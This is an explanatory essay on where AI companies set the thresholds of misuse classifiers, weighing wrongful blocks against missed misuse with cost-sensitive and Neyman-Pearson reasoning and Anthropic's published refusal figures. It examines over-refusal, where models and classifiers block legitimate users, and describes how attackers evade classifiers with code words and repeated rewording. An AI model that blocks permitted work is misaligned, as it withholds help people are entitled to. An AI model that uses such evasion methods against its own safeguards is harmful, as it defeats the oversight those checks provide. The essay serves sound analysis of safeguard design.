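# How many false positives should an AI misuse classifier accept when the costs of caution are hidden?

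## What does a misuse classifier do, and what does its threshold decide?

A misuse classifier is an automated system that screens an AI model's traffic for signs that someone wants help causing serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies run it alongside a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The classifier scores each request or answer for how likely it is to involve misuse. If the score passes a set number, called the threshold, the system intervenes, usually by blocking the exchange.

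A lower threshold stops more misuse, but it also stops more people who wanted nothing harmful, such as a nurse asking about a toxin or an engineer testing her own firm's defences. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Since harmful and harmless requests can look alike, a company that sets a threshold is choosing how many errors of each kind to accept.

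### The path of one request

Suppose a veterinary student asks a chatbot how long anthrax spores survive in soil. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, developed at Anthropic, in which the question first goes to an input classifier. The researchers trained this classifier, which is a language model, on artificial examples of harmful and harmless text. They generated the examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In an example from Anthropic's blog post about the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

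If the question scores below the threshold, the model begins to answer, and an output classifier scores the answer at every token (a word or a piece of one), estimating whether the whole answer will turn out harmful. As soon as any one score passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off, so the student may see only half a paragraph.

Scoring questions and answers separately can miss harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked innocent by itself. The researchers therefore switched to a classifier that scores the answer together with the question. They also added a probe, a small calculation on the numbers inside the model as it generates text, which takes much less compute than the classifier. The probe scores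 all traffic, and only exchanges above its threshold go on to the classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

This arrangement has two thresholds. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, while the whole system flagged 0.05%. The developers can set the probe's threshold low because a flag there uses some computing time but doesn't block an answer. If they set it too high, more harmful exchanges will score below it and never reach the second check. OpenAI built a similar pair of checks for its GPT-5 model in 2025. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decided which category of biological threat, if any, the response fell into.

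When a score passes the final threshold, the system may block the request. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface then receive a response marked as a refusal, with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A milder outcome is a fallback, in which the system sends the same request to a less capable model. Flagged biology questions to Claude Fable 5, for example, go to Opus 5, which can offer less help to someone planning a weapon. If users have turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, according to an Anthropic help page. A company can also sort flags by confidence. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a freely downloadable classifier, suggests blocking a high-confidence cyber-abuse prompt automatically and sending more doubtful cases to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer.

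Some consequences of a flag last beyond the request. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how a blocked response can lead to automated review, human review where needed, suspension of the account and, in egregious cases, a report to the police. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their own users. OpenAI cuts off that identifier after a high-confidence violation, and says in its documentation that it cannot currently unblock an individual one. A mistaken flag can therefore leave a user with anything from a slightly weaker answer to no access to the service.

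### Blocks and refusals

The model can also decline a request itself, because companies train their models, separately from the classifier, to turn down dangerous requests. When a model declines a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. To the user, it looks much like a classifier's block. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the company's interface labels both as a "refusal", and a developer has to check the category field to learn that a classifier was responsible.

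The two problems have different remedies, however. Moving a classifier's threshold means changing a number, while changing what a model declines generally means more training, so progress on one may not carry over to the other. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and declined fewer harmless ones. That month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the extra checks around the model could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

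Companies add classifiers because safety training alone is easy to bypass. Sharma and colleagues tested thousands of jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, on a version of Claude. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised that to over 95%.

### Two errors and four rates

A classifier can be wrong in two ways. It can stop a legitimate request, which is a false positive or wrongful block. Or it can let a harmful request through, which is a false negative or missed misuse. Four rates describe how often this happens and in what surroundings:

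- The **false-positive rate** is the number of wrongful blocks divided by the number of legitimate requests.
- **Recall** is the number of harmful requests caught divided by the number of harmful requests.
- **Precision** is the number of correct blocks divided by the number of all blocks.
- The **base rate** is the number of harmful requests divided by the number of all requests.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of wrongful blocks. *DACTYL* (2025), a study of software that detects AI-written text, distinguishes them using the example of student essays. The false-positive rate is the share of honest students who are accused, while precision is the share of accused students who really cheated. In a school where hardly anyone cheats, a detector could accuse only 1% of honest students and still be wrong in most of its accusations.

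A false-positive rate also depends on whose requests are counted, and a single average over all users can hide large differences. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe to detect cyberattacks and tested it on several kinds of harmless traffic without changing its thresholds. It flagged 5.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, even though a session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, giving many more chances for a false alarm.

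Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside the scope it has chosen to restrict, and for Fable 5 that scope includes dual-use virology. A classifier that blocks a vaccine researcher's virology question has therefore worked as designed, even though the block is wrongful in the sense defined above. As a safety margin, Anthropic also blocks some requests it considers very likely benign, so that fewer harmful ones get past.

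### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's recall against its false-positive rate, with each point showing the two rates at one threshold. At the highest threshold the classifier blocks nothing, so both rates are zero, and at the lowest it blocks everything, so both are 100%. Between these extremes, a company that lowers the threshold gets more recall but also more wrongful blocks.

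Alfano and colleagues give two points on such a curve, from running their probe on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests. At the higher threshold, it caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. At the lower threshold, it caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%, which is about 111 more harmful requests and 28 more harmless ones.

A better classifier has a different curve, so it can catch more harm at the same false positive rate. In the main test of the same study, the researchers compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a classifier. They set both to flag at most 5% of a calibration set of harmless transcripts. On new transcripts, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Kimi K3 could have caught more with a lower threshold, but only by flagging more harmless work. Sharma and colleagues also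 found that their larger classifiers caught more when false positives were held fixed.

One classifier can be better than another at some thresholds and worse at others, because their curves can cross. On single requests, as opposed to long transcripts, the probe did best overall when measured across all thresholds, but all three general-purpose models in the comparison beat it where false-positive rates were below 10%. A company that can tolerate only a few wrongful blocks should compare classifiers in that region and can ignore most of the rest of the graph.

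A reported improvement in a classifier may reflect a looser threshold, a better ability to tell cases apart, or both. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution behind Fable 5's biology classifier, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing. Either change could produce a drop like that. Anthropic says the new version is better at subtle distinctions and also allows many requests that fell within the old safety margin, which suggests some of each.

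None of this determines where to set the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one with the highest recall among those that stayed under preset caps on false positives. That procedure is sensible once someone has chosen the caps, which the curve does not determine.

### Ten harmful requests in ten million

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

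| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | about 5,000 | about 9,995,000 | 9,999,990 |
| Harmful requests | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 10 |

About 5,010 requests end in a block, and 9 or 10 of those blocks are correct. Precision is roughly 0.2%. The general formula, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives in slightly different notation, is

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate].

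With a base rate of one in a million, the numerator is 0.00000095 and the false-positive term in the denominator is about 0.0005, so precision is about 0.2%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of about 16%, and at one in 1,000 it would be about 66%.

The numbers are invented, but the 0.05% is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues reported the same refusal rate for production queries. Their figure covers all traffic, so it isn't strictly a false-positive rate, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are nearly equal when misuse is very rare.

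The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a related problem, detecting when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector in the paper scored a seemingly respectable 0.879 on the usual measure of how well it ranks attacked runs above clean ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With attacks in 2% of runs, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and with attacks in 0.1% of runs, only 0.4% of its alerts were true.

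Precision measured on a test set therefore has to be adjusted before it can be applied to real users. OpenAI reported that the second of its two biology checks had 84% recall and 65% precision on a deliberately difficult set of examples, and said it had prioritized recall over precision. If harmful requests are much rarer in daily traffic than in that set, and the check's false positive and false negative rates stay the same, far fewer than 65% of its blocks in daily use will be correct.

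To judge the threshold, a company needs to know how much harm each kind of error does as well as how often it happens. Precision only counts blocks, so 5,000 wrongful blocks against 10 catches doesn't by itself show that the threshold is absurd. In the example, the service makes about 530 wrongful blocks per catch. Suppose each of them wastes ten minutes of somebody's time. Each catch then takes close to 90 hours, spread across many people. That is well worth it if the request would have helped someone build a weapon that kills thousands. If the answer would only have repeated a textbook, or if the same person got it elsewhere that afternoon, the 90 hours prevented very little harm. Ten minutes may also be the wrong figure, if one of those 5,000 people was a doctor with a patient waiting.

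The company is much more likely to hear about missed misuse than about a false positive. Most missed misuse goes unnoticed, but a case that ends in an attack has victims and an investigation, and reporters will name the company whose model helped. The veterinary student whose question is wrongly flagged gets a weaker answer or none. She rephrases, goes elsewhere or drops the question, and nobody reports it. The company can count its blocks, but it can't tell which ones were mistakes without reviewing them, and its logs don't show what she would have done with the answer.

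Drug approval is the best-studied case of the same imbalance. A regulator who approves a harmful drug can expect identifiable victims and public hearings, but patients who go without a useful drug because a regulator held it back may never learn what would have helped them. Researchers have been measuring this delay, known as drug lag, and debating how much harm it does since the 1970s.

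## Where would the threshold go if every cost were known?

If a company knew what every wrongful block and every missed misuse would cost, it could find the right threshold using cost-sensitive classification. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the basic rule, which is to estimate how probable each possibility is and then take the action with the lowest expected cost. That can mean acting on the less likely possibility. A bank may sensibly refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraud would cost it far more than annoying a customer.

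### The break-even probability

Take a request that has probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful block and C_FN the cost of missed misuse, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Answering is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

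p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose a wrongful block costs $10 and a missed misuse costs $100,000. The cut-off is then 10 ÷ 100,010, or about a 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse. If 5,000 requests look alike and exactly one is harmful, blocking them all wrongs 4,999 people, at a cost of $49,990, and saves $100,000. The company should block them, even though nearly every block is a mistake.

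The table changes one invented cost at a time.

| Cost of a wrongful block | Cost of missed misuse | Block if the chance of misuse is above about |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 | $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $100 | $100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10 | $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $5 | $100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The cut-off depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two kinds of mistake, so a company that can't put a figure on either may still be able to say that one is roughly 10,000 times worse. The last row covers a fallback to a weaker answer and assumes that this loses the user half as much as no answer. Each false positive then does less harm, so more of them are justified and the cut-off drops. But an attacker gets the weaker answer too. If it is half as useful to him as the full one, diverting his request prevents only half the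 harm, and the cut-off goes back to 1 in 10,000.

The costs also vary from request to request. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate customer costs the bank $20 and refusing a fraudster is worth $20. Approving a legitimate purchase earns 2% of its price, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase once it passes about 4%. By the same logic, a company should block a question about making a pathogen more contagious at a much lower probability of misuse than a request for help with a suspicious email.

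If nobody has measured the cost of a wrongful block and the company enters zero, the cut-off becomes 0 ÷ 100,000, which is zero. Every request has some chance of being harmful, so the service blocks everything. Elkan states the general rule that if a false positive costs no more than a correct decision, the best policy is to label every case positive. No AI company blocks every request, so every company's threshold already implies some positive cost for wrongful blocks, whether or not anyone has written it down.

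A more likely mistake is to count only the company's losses. Suppose a wrongful block costs the user $10 but costs the company ten cents in support time and cancelled subscriptions. If the company uses only its own loss, the cut-off falls to 1 in a million. In the earlier example, where one request in a million is harmful, the company would then block anything more suspicious than the average request.

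The company can also count the same loss twice. Elkan describes an opportunity cost as a forgone benefit and warns that people often measure such costs from inconsistent starting points. If a blocked engineer loses an hour of work, the company can count that hour as a cost of blocking or as a benefit of answering. If it counts the hour as both, it doubles C_FP and blocks too little.

### The same rule on the curve

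The break-even rule applies to one request at a time. To choose a threshold for all of them, a company can use the ROC curve of recall against the false-positive rate. Let b be the base rate. Each small reduction in the threshold costs (1 − b) × C_FP times the rise in the false-positive rate, and saves b × C_FN times the rise in recall. The company should keep going until the two are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve is

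slope = [(1 − b) ÷ b] × [C_FP ÷ C_FN].

The formula comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals and psychologists then applied to human judgement. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give a fuller version that includes the benefits of correct decisions. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to AI models in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They measure separately how well a model's refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests and how readily the model refuses. The slope formula concerns only how readily it refuses.

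If one request in a million is harmful, and we use the invented costs of $10 per wrongful block and $100,000 per missed harmful request, the best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve is about 100. At that point, raising the false-positive rate by 0.01 percentage points raises recall by about one percentage point. Over ten million requests, that change would wrongly block 1,000 more requests, costing $10,000, and catch an average of 0.1 more harmful ones, avoiding $10,000 in costs.

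Real curves can be much flatter than that. Alfano and colleagues reported two thresholds for their cyberattack probe. Moving from the higher to the lower raised recall by 11.1 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 3.7, a slope of 3. At a base rate of one in a million, that move is worthwhile only if a missed misuse does over 330,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block. But their harmless examples were cybersecurity questions, and misuse is presumably more common among those than in all traffic. If one such question in 1,000 were harmful, a ratio of 333 would be enough.

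The base rate therefore matters as much as the costs, but people who set thresholds have often ignored it. Swets and colleagues describe how manufacturers of HIV blood tests chose thresholds for screening donated blood and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With the costs held constant, the best slope would fall from about 3,000 to about 1. An AI company that applies one threshold to schoolchildren, security firms and anonymous new accounts may be making the same mistake.

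People use the calculation when the costs are easy to price. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) chooses a threshold for a monitor that checks an AI system's customer-service drafts. It assumes that an error costs $50 if it reaches a customer and that a senior agent's time reviewing a correct draft costs $0.42. When 2% of drafts contained errors, the cheapest option was a single detector with a high threshold. When 20% did, it was better to flag a draft if either of two detectors fired.

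Before a company can apply the formula, it usually has to convert its classifier's score into the probability the formula uses. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) reports that many developers of safeguard classifiers act at a score of 0.5, but it found that two widely used classifiers did best at around 0.1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Elkan shows how to convert a score when the base rate changes. Suppose a classifier learned from examples that were half harmful and gives accurate probabilities for that mixture. In a service where one request in a million is harmful, a score of 0.5 means a one-in-a-million chance of misuse. A score of 0.99 means a chance of about 1 in 10,000, which is the cut-off from the invented costs. Someone who saw only the 0.99 threshold might think the company reckless, even though it blocks requests with as little as a 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse.

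### What goes into the cost of missed misuse

The invented $100,000 has to come from somewhere. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from a whole model by multiplying the number of attempted attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. For a single harmful request, the equivalent is

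C_FN = (chance of harm if answered − chance of harm if blocked) × size of the harm.

Suppose the harm would be $1 billion, the damage figure in California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk from AI. Suppose also that someone who makes a certain harmful request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that harm if the model answers. The expected harm from that person is then $1 million. But if the model refuses, the person can turn to a textbook, a search engine or a weaker model, and might still have a 0.9 in 1,000 chance. Answering adds only 0.1 in 1,000 to the chance of harm, so C_FN is $100,000. If the other sources were just as good as the model, C_FN would be zero however large the harm, because blocking the request wouldn't make it less likely.

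*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes several ways an answer can add to harm: it can make an attack more likely to succeed, increase the number of attacks, or let attackers go after bigger and better-defended victims. A company that asks only whether its model makes a skilled hacker more skilled would overlook the harm from an assistant that lets an unskilled one send a million convincing emails.

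How much an AI's answer raises the risk of a biological attack depends on which stage of the attack it helps with. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. Suppose an answer raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 50% to 100%, while the chance of getting through everything after that is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance doubles from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, but that adds only 1 in 20,000 because growing and spreading the agent is still hard. A model that also helped with the laboratory work would add much more.

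These quantities are hard to estimate. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues put the added harm from public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at $67.9 billion a year. They stress that many of the inputs are their own assumptions, and the figure leaves out the help that the same model gives to defenders. About 73% of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders cancelled three-quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. For biology, where the potential harm is greatest, they found the evidence too thin to give a figure, so the formula's input is weakest there.

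The threshold can be calculated even when costs are uncertain, because the rule needs only the average cost. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure for combining experts' estimates, and their uncertainty, into a range of possible totals. But the average can be far from the typical cost. If 999 missed requests in 1,000 cause no damage and the other causes $100 million of damage, C_FN is $100,000. A company could see hundreds of harmless misses and still learn very little about whether that figure is right.

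### What a stricter setting adds

A company deciding whether to lower its threshold should look only at the requests the change would newly block, because averages can mislead. In the example of ten million requests, ten of them harmful, the classifier had 95% recall and made about 5,000 wrongful blocks. Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall to 97% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%, or about 50,000 wrongful blocks. The stricter system would average about 5,200 wrongful blocks per catch, which seems worthwhile because it is below the limit of 10,000 set by the invented costs.

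Tightening the threshold adds 45,000 wrongful blocks and 0.2 catches, or 225,000 wrongful blocks for each extra catch. It costs $450,000 and saves $20,000. The stricter system looks good on average only because the blocks made under the looser threshold saved much more than they cost.

Even the gain of 0.2 depends on blocked attackers giving up. Suppose instead that an attacker rewords the request and tries again, and that each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. He needs 20 attempts on average at 95% recall and 100 at 99%. If he is willing to try only once, he succeeds 5% of the time at 95% recall and 1% at 99%. If he is willing to try up to 20 times, those figures rise to 64% and 18%. With 500 attempts he is almost certain to succeed at either setting, so the stricter threshold makes the most difference against attackers willing to make a moderate number of attempts.

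*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models safeguards as adding to the time an attacker must spend. Paid testers try to get around the safeguards, and the developer records how long they take for each harmful request they complete. The model adds this time to the time an attack would take anyway, then estimates how many attackers would be willing to spend the total.

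If each attempt takes five minutes and a project needs answers to 50 blocked questions, raising recall from 95% to 99% increases the time spent on evasion from about 83 hours to about 417. That could well deter an amateur. If the project needs only one answer, the extra delay of less than seven hours would deter hardly anyone. Clymer and colleagues accordingly say their argument is difficult to make for threats where a few requests can do significant harm.

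Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation could overestimate or underestimate the benefit of a stricter setting. Repeated flags may get an attacker's account banned, which would make the benefit larger than calculated. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse or share it, and the threshold then hardly matters for anyone who has it. Legitimate users have less reason to try 20 wordings, so a stricter setting can stop many of them completely while only slowing down attackers.

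### Fixing a minimum recall instead

Because C_FN is hard to estimate, a company might prefer a method that doesn't require it. Simić (2020), in *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers*, describes a well-known one, the Neyman–Pearson rule, which limits the more serious error and then makes the other error as rare as possible. For example, a company might require a misuse classifier to have at least 97% recall, then choose the threshold with the fewest wrongful blocks. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) recommends this approach for medical screening, where some consequences of an error, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to price.

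A recall target is easy to state, and an outsider can test it. If the target comes from a serious study of what attackers need, it may also be better grounded than an invented dollar figure.

A recall target still implies a judgement about costs. Li, Tong and Li (2020) explain in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* that, in principle, each error limit leads to the same classifier as some pair of costs. In the example above, a company that insists on 97% recall instead of 95% accepts 225,000 more wrongful blocks to catch one more case of misuse. It is therefore treating a missed case as at least 225,000 times as bad as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block costs $10, the company is valuing a missed case at $2.25 million or more. The company may believe that, but it can set a recall target without stating the figure.

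The number of wrongful blocks the company implicitly accepts for each extra catch can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If harmful requests become ten times rarer and the company keeps its 97% target, that number rises to 2.25 million. The cost rule would move the threshold instead. A cap on the false-positive rate, like the one Sharma and colleagues used for Anthropic's classifiers, has the opposite weakness, because it limits the harm to legitimate users but not the amount of misuse that gets through.

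Some buyers of warning systems require a high rate of detection without mentioning false alarms, a requirement that an alarm could meet by sounding constantly. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly did this, and that manufacturers were willing to comply.

A company also has to check that it achieves its target. Li and colleagues simulated a common shortcut: adjusting the costs until the error measured on test data falls below the limit. With a limit of 10%, the true error was above the limit in 82.5% of runs in the worst of their 12 settings. Better methods leave a margin. To be 95% confident of at least 95% recall, a company needs its classifier to catch all of at least 59 harmful test requests that weren't used in training. For 99% recall, it needs at least 299. Even then, the guarantee covers only requests like the ones in the test, and attackers look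 for different ones.

### Can a tiny chance of catastrophe justify any number of blocks?

Some possible harms are so large that they seem to outweigh everything else in the formula. Suppose an engineered pandemic would do $100 trillion of damage, and answering a virology question has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing it. The expected harm is $100, ten times the invented cost of a wrongful block, so the company should refuse. But it's hard to rule out a one-in-a-trillion chance for almost any biology question, so the argument seems to justify blocking all of them.

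The multiplication is right, but the probability is a guess. If the chance is instead one in 100 trillion, the expected harm is $1 and the company should answer. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart by testing a model or studying its users, so the decision depends entirely on that guess.

The argument also assumes that blocking removes the whole risk. As a company blocks more innocent-looking requests, each additional round of blocking catches less misuse. Determined attackers rephrase their requests, and some would find the answer elsewhere. If a blocked attacker has a 99% chance of getting equally good help from another source, a block that would otherwise prevent $100 of expected harm prevents only $1.

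The benefits of answering can be just as large and as unlikely as the harms. Some people who ask about dangerous viruses develop vaccines against them. If an answer has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the same $100 trillion pandemic, a wrongful block also costs $100 in expectation. Anyone who counts minute chances of causing a disaster also has to count minute chances of preventing one. The two chances may not be equal, and the size of the disaster doesn't show which is larger. Finding that out takes evidence about who asks and what they do with the answers.

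Aviation has long had to deal with rare disasters, and its thresholds haven't depended on high stakes alone. Swets and colleagues discuss technicians who look for cracks in aircraft wings. Cracks are so rare that reporting one on the slightest suspicion would ground an unworkable number of sound planes, even though a missed crack risks lives and a false alarm wastes money. The US Federal Aviation Administration considered a detector of explosives in luggage that had 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. By one estimate, it would raise five million false alarms for each real bomb.

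Too many false alarms can also make people less safe. The same agency once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they seriously distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Similarly, when an AI company's staff review flagged conversations, a reviewer with thousands of innocent cases to read may miss real misuse. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative risk estimates could amount to "crying wolf".

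Catastrophic harm should still count heavily. If missing a harmful request in some field costs $100 million on average, and a wrongful block costs $10, the cut-off is a 1 in 10 million chance of misuse. A company with good reason to believe those figures should block large parts of that field, including many requests from honest researchers, while still answering questions on unrelated subjects such as cooking. But it needs evidence, rather than a bare possibility, that its answers would add substantially to what an attacker can already do.

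### Waiting to learn

A defender of strict thresholds can reply that a company that blocks too much can relax the threshold next year, but it can't take back an answer that helped someone start a pandemic. While the risks are poorly understood, it may be worth blocking now and deciding later. The simple formula leaves out the value of keeping a decision open, which economists call option value.

Another invented example shows how this can change the answer. Suppose that answering a certain class of virology questions would be worth $5 million a year for ten years, but there is a 10% chance that it would lead to $200 million of harm. Allowing the answers now is worth $50 million minus $20 million, or $30 million, while blocking them forever is worth nothing. But suppose a year of research would show for certain whether the answers are dangerous. The company could wait, then allow them only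 if they are safe. That is worth 90% of the $45 million from the remaining nine years, or $40.5 million, so waiting is best even though the answers are worth allowing on average.

The result depends on the research. If the company blocks the questions for a year and learns nothing, it faces the same choice with nine years of benefit left. Allowing the answers is then worth $25 million, and the delay has cost $5 million. So a company that defends a strict threshold on these grounds should be able to say what it is studying and what result would lead it to relax the threshold. Blocking produces little evidence, so the company also has to collect it deliberately, for example by testing how much the model helps novices in the laboratory or by giving verified researchers access first.

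The case for waiting is strongest when harm would come faster than the company could react. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when someone publishes a way around all of a model's safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, because amateurs need time to carry out an attack, and the developer allows itself one month to respond. A developer can correct a threshold that is too loose in those conditions, but not when a single answer could lead to an attack within days.

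The harm from some wrongful blocks can't be undone either. A researcher who gets her answer a year late may still develop the treatment, but too late for patients who died in the meantime.

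## Where have AI companies set the threshold?

Since 2025, Anthropic has published figures that show how its settings have changed. The figures don't form a single series, because the company has counted conversations, queries, sessions and fallbacks at different times.

| Published | System | Figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
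| Early 2025 | Improved classifiers, same subjects | about 1.74% | False positives on Claude.ai traffic |
| Early 2025 | Improved classifiers, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points | Rise in refusals over 5,000 sampled conversations |
| January 2026 | Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% | Share of all queries flagged |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 at launch | under 5% | Share of sessions with any fallback |
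| August 2026 | Fable 5, biology classifier retrained | about 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | about 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer | Requests blocked in early tests |

### From 44% to 0.05%

Sharma and colleagues designed their prototype and set its thresholds to make it hard to break. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Nearly all of those requests must have been harmless, since few people ask a chatbot about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks, 183 active testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject. But Anthropic conceded that a system that refused so many requests might not be practical to deploy.

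The researchers then added more kinds of harmless content to the classifier's rules, made the training examples more varied and recalibrated the thresholds. On the same weapons subjects, false positives were about 1.74% of traffic. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable among questions about chemistry.

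Sharma and colleagues used stated caps on false positives for the chemical-weapons version of their classifiers. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives in longer conversations and wrongly block at most 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, they could add at most 5 percentage points. The round numbers suggest a judgement about what users would tolerate, more than a calculation of the harm false positives cause.

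A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, measured during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score real traffic without acting on it. Their own version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic. On that comparison, refusals fell by just under a third. They also compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the earlier system, a more than sevenfold difference, but the 0.38% was a rise in refusals, measured on a small sample with a different set of rules.

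Two intermediate designs in the same paper refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final design needed far less compute to run and may also have been harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 against the previous design. This is only weak evidence of an improvement, because they would have expected to find 1.7 at the previous design's rate.

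By January 2026 Anthropic had a weapons classifier that flagged about one query in 2,000. Complaints still rose that spring, after the company released Claude Opus 4.7. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, counts more than 30 complaints in April on the GitHub page for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Users described blocks on prompts in Russian, on structural biology and on material from a cybersecurity course. Some had an approved exemption for security work that the system did not recognise.

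These complaints don't contradict the 0.05% figure, because they concerned a different model and a classifier that enforced Anthropic's general usage policy, while the 0.05% came from a classifier for weapons questions. Calculating a rate from the 30 complaints would also require knowing how many people used the tool and how many were blocked but did not complain.

### Fable 5 and the block on biology

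Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. For earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and because models had become better at practical science. For instance, without special training, the model behind Fable 5 beat specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That virus carries gene therapies into the body, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

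Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. In August it said more bluntly that it had intentionally launched with almost all biology queries blocked. It said that building a narrower classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

Avoiding a delay is a good reason to have released Fable 5 with a biology classifier, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose one this broad. Compared with a delay, almost nobody lost anything, since a programmer got Fable 5 in June instead of August and a biologist could still use Opus 4.8. But Anthropic could also have launched with a somewhat looser classifier, which would have given the biologist whatever Fable 5 could add to Opus 4.8's answer. Anthropic justified the breadth by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that its tests showed Fable 5 could give an attacker significant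 help unavailable elsewhere. It published no estimate of the harm from misuse or of the loss to biologists, either at launch or with the August revision.

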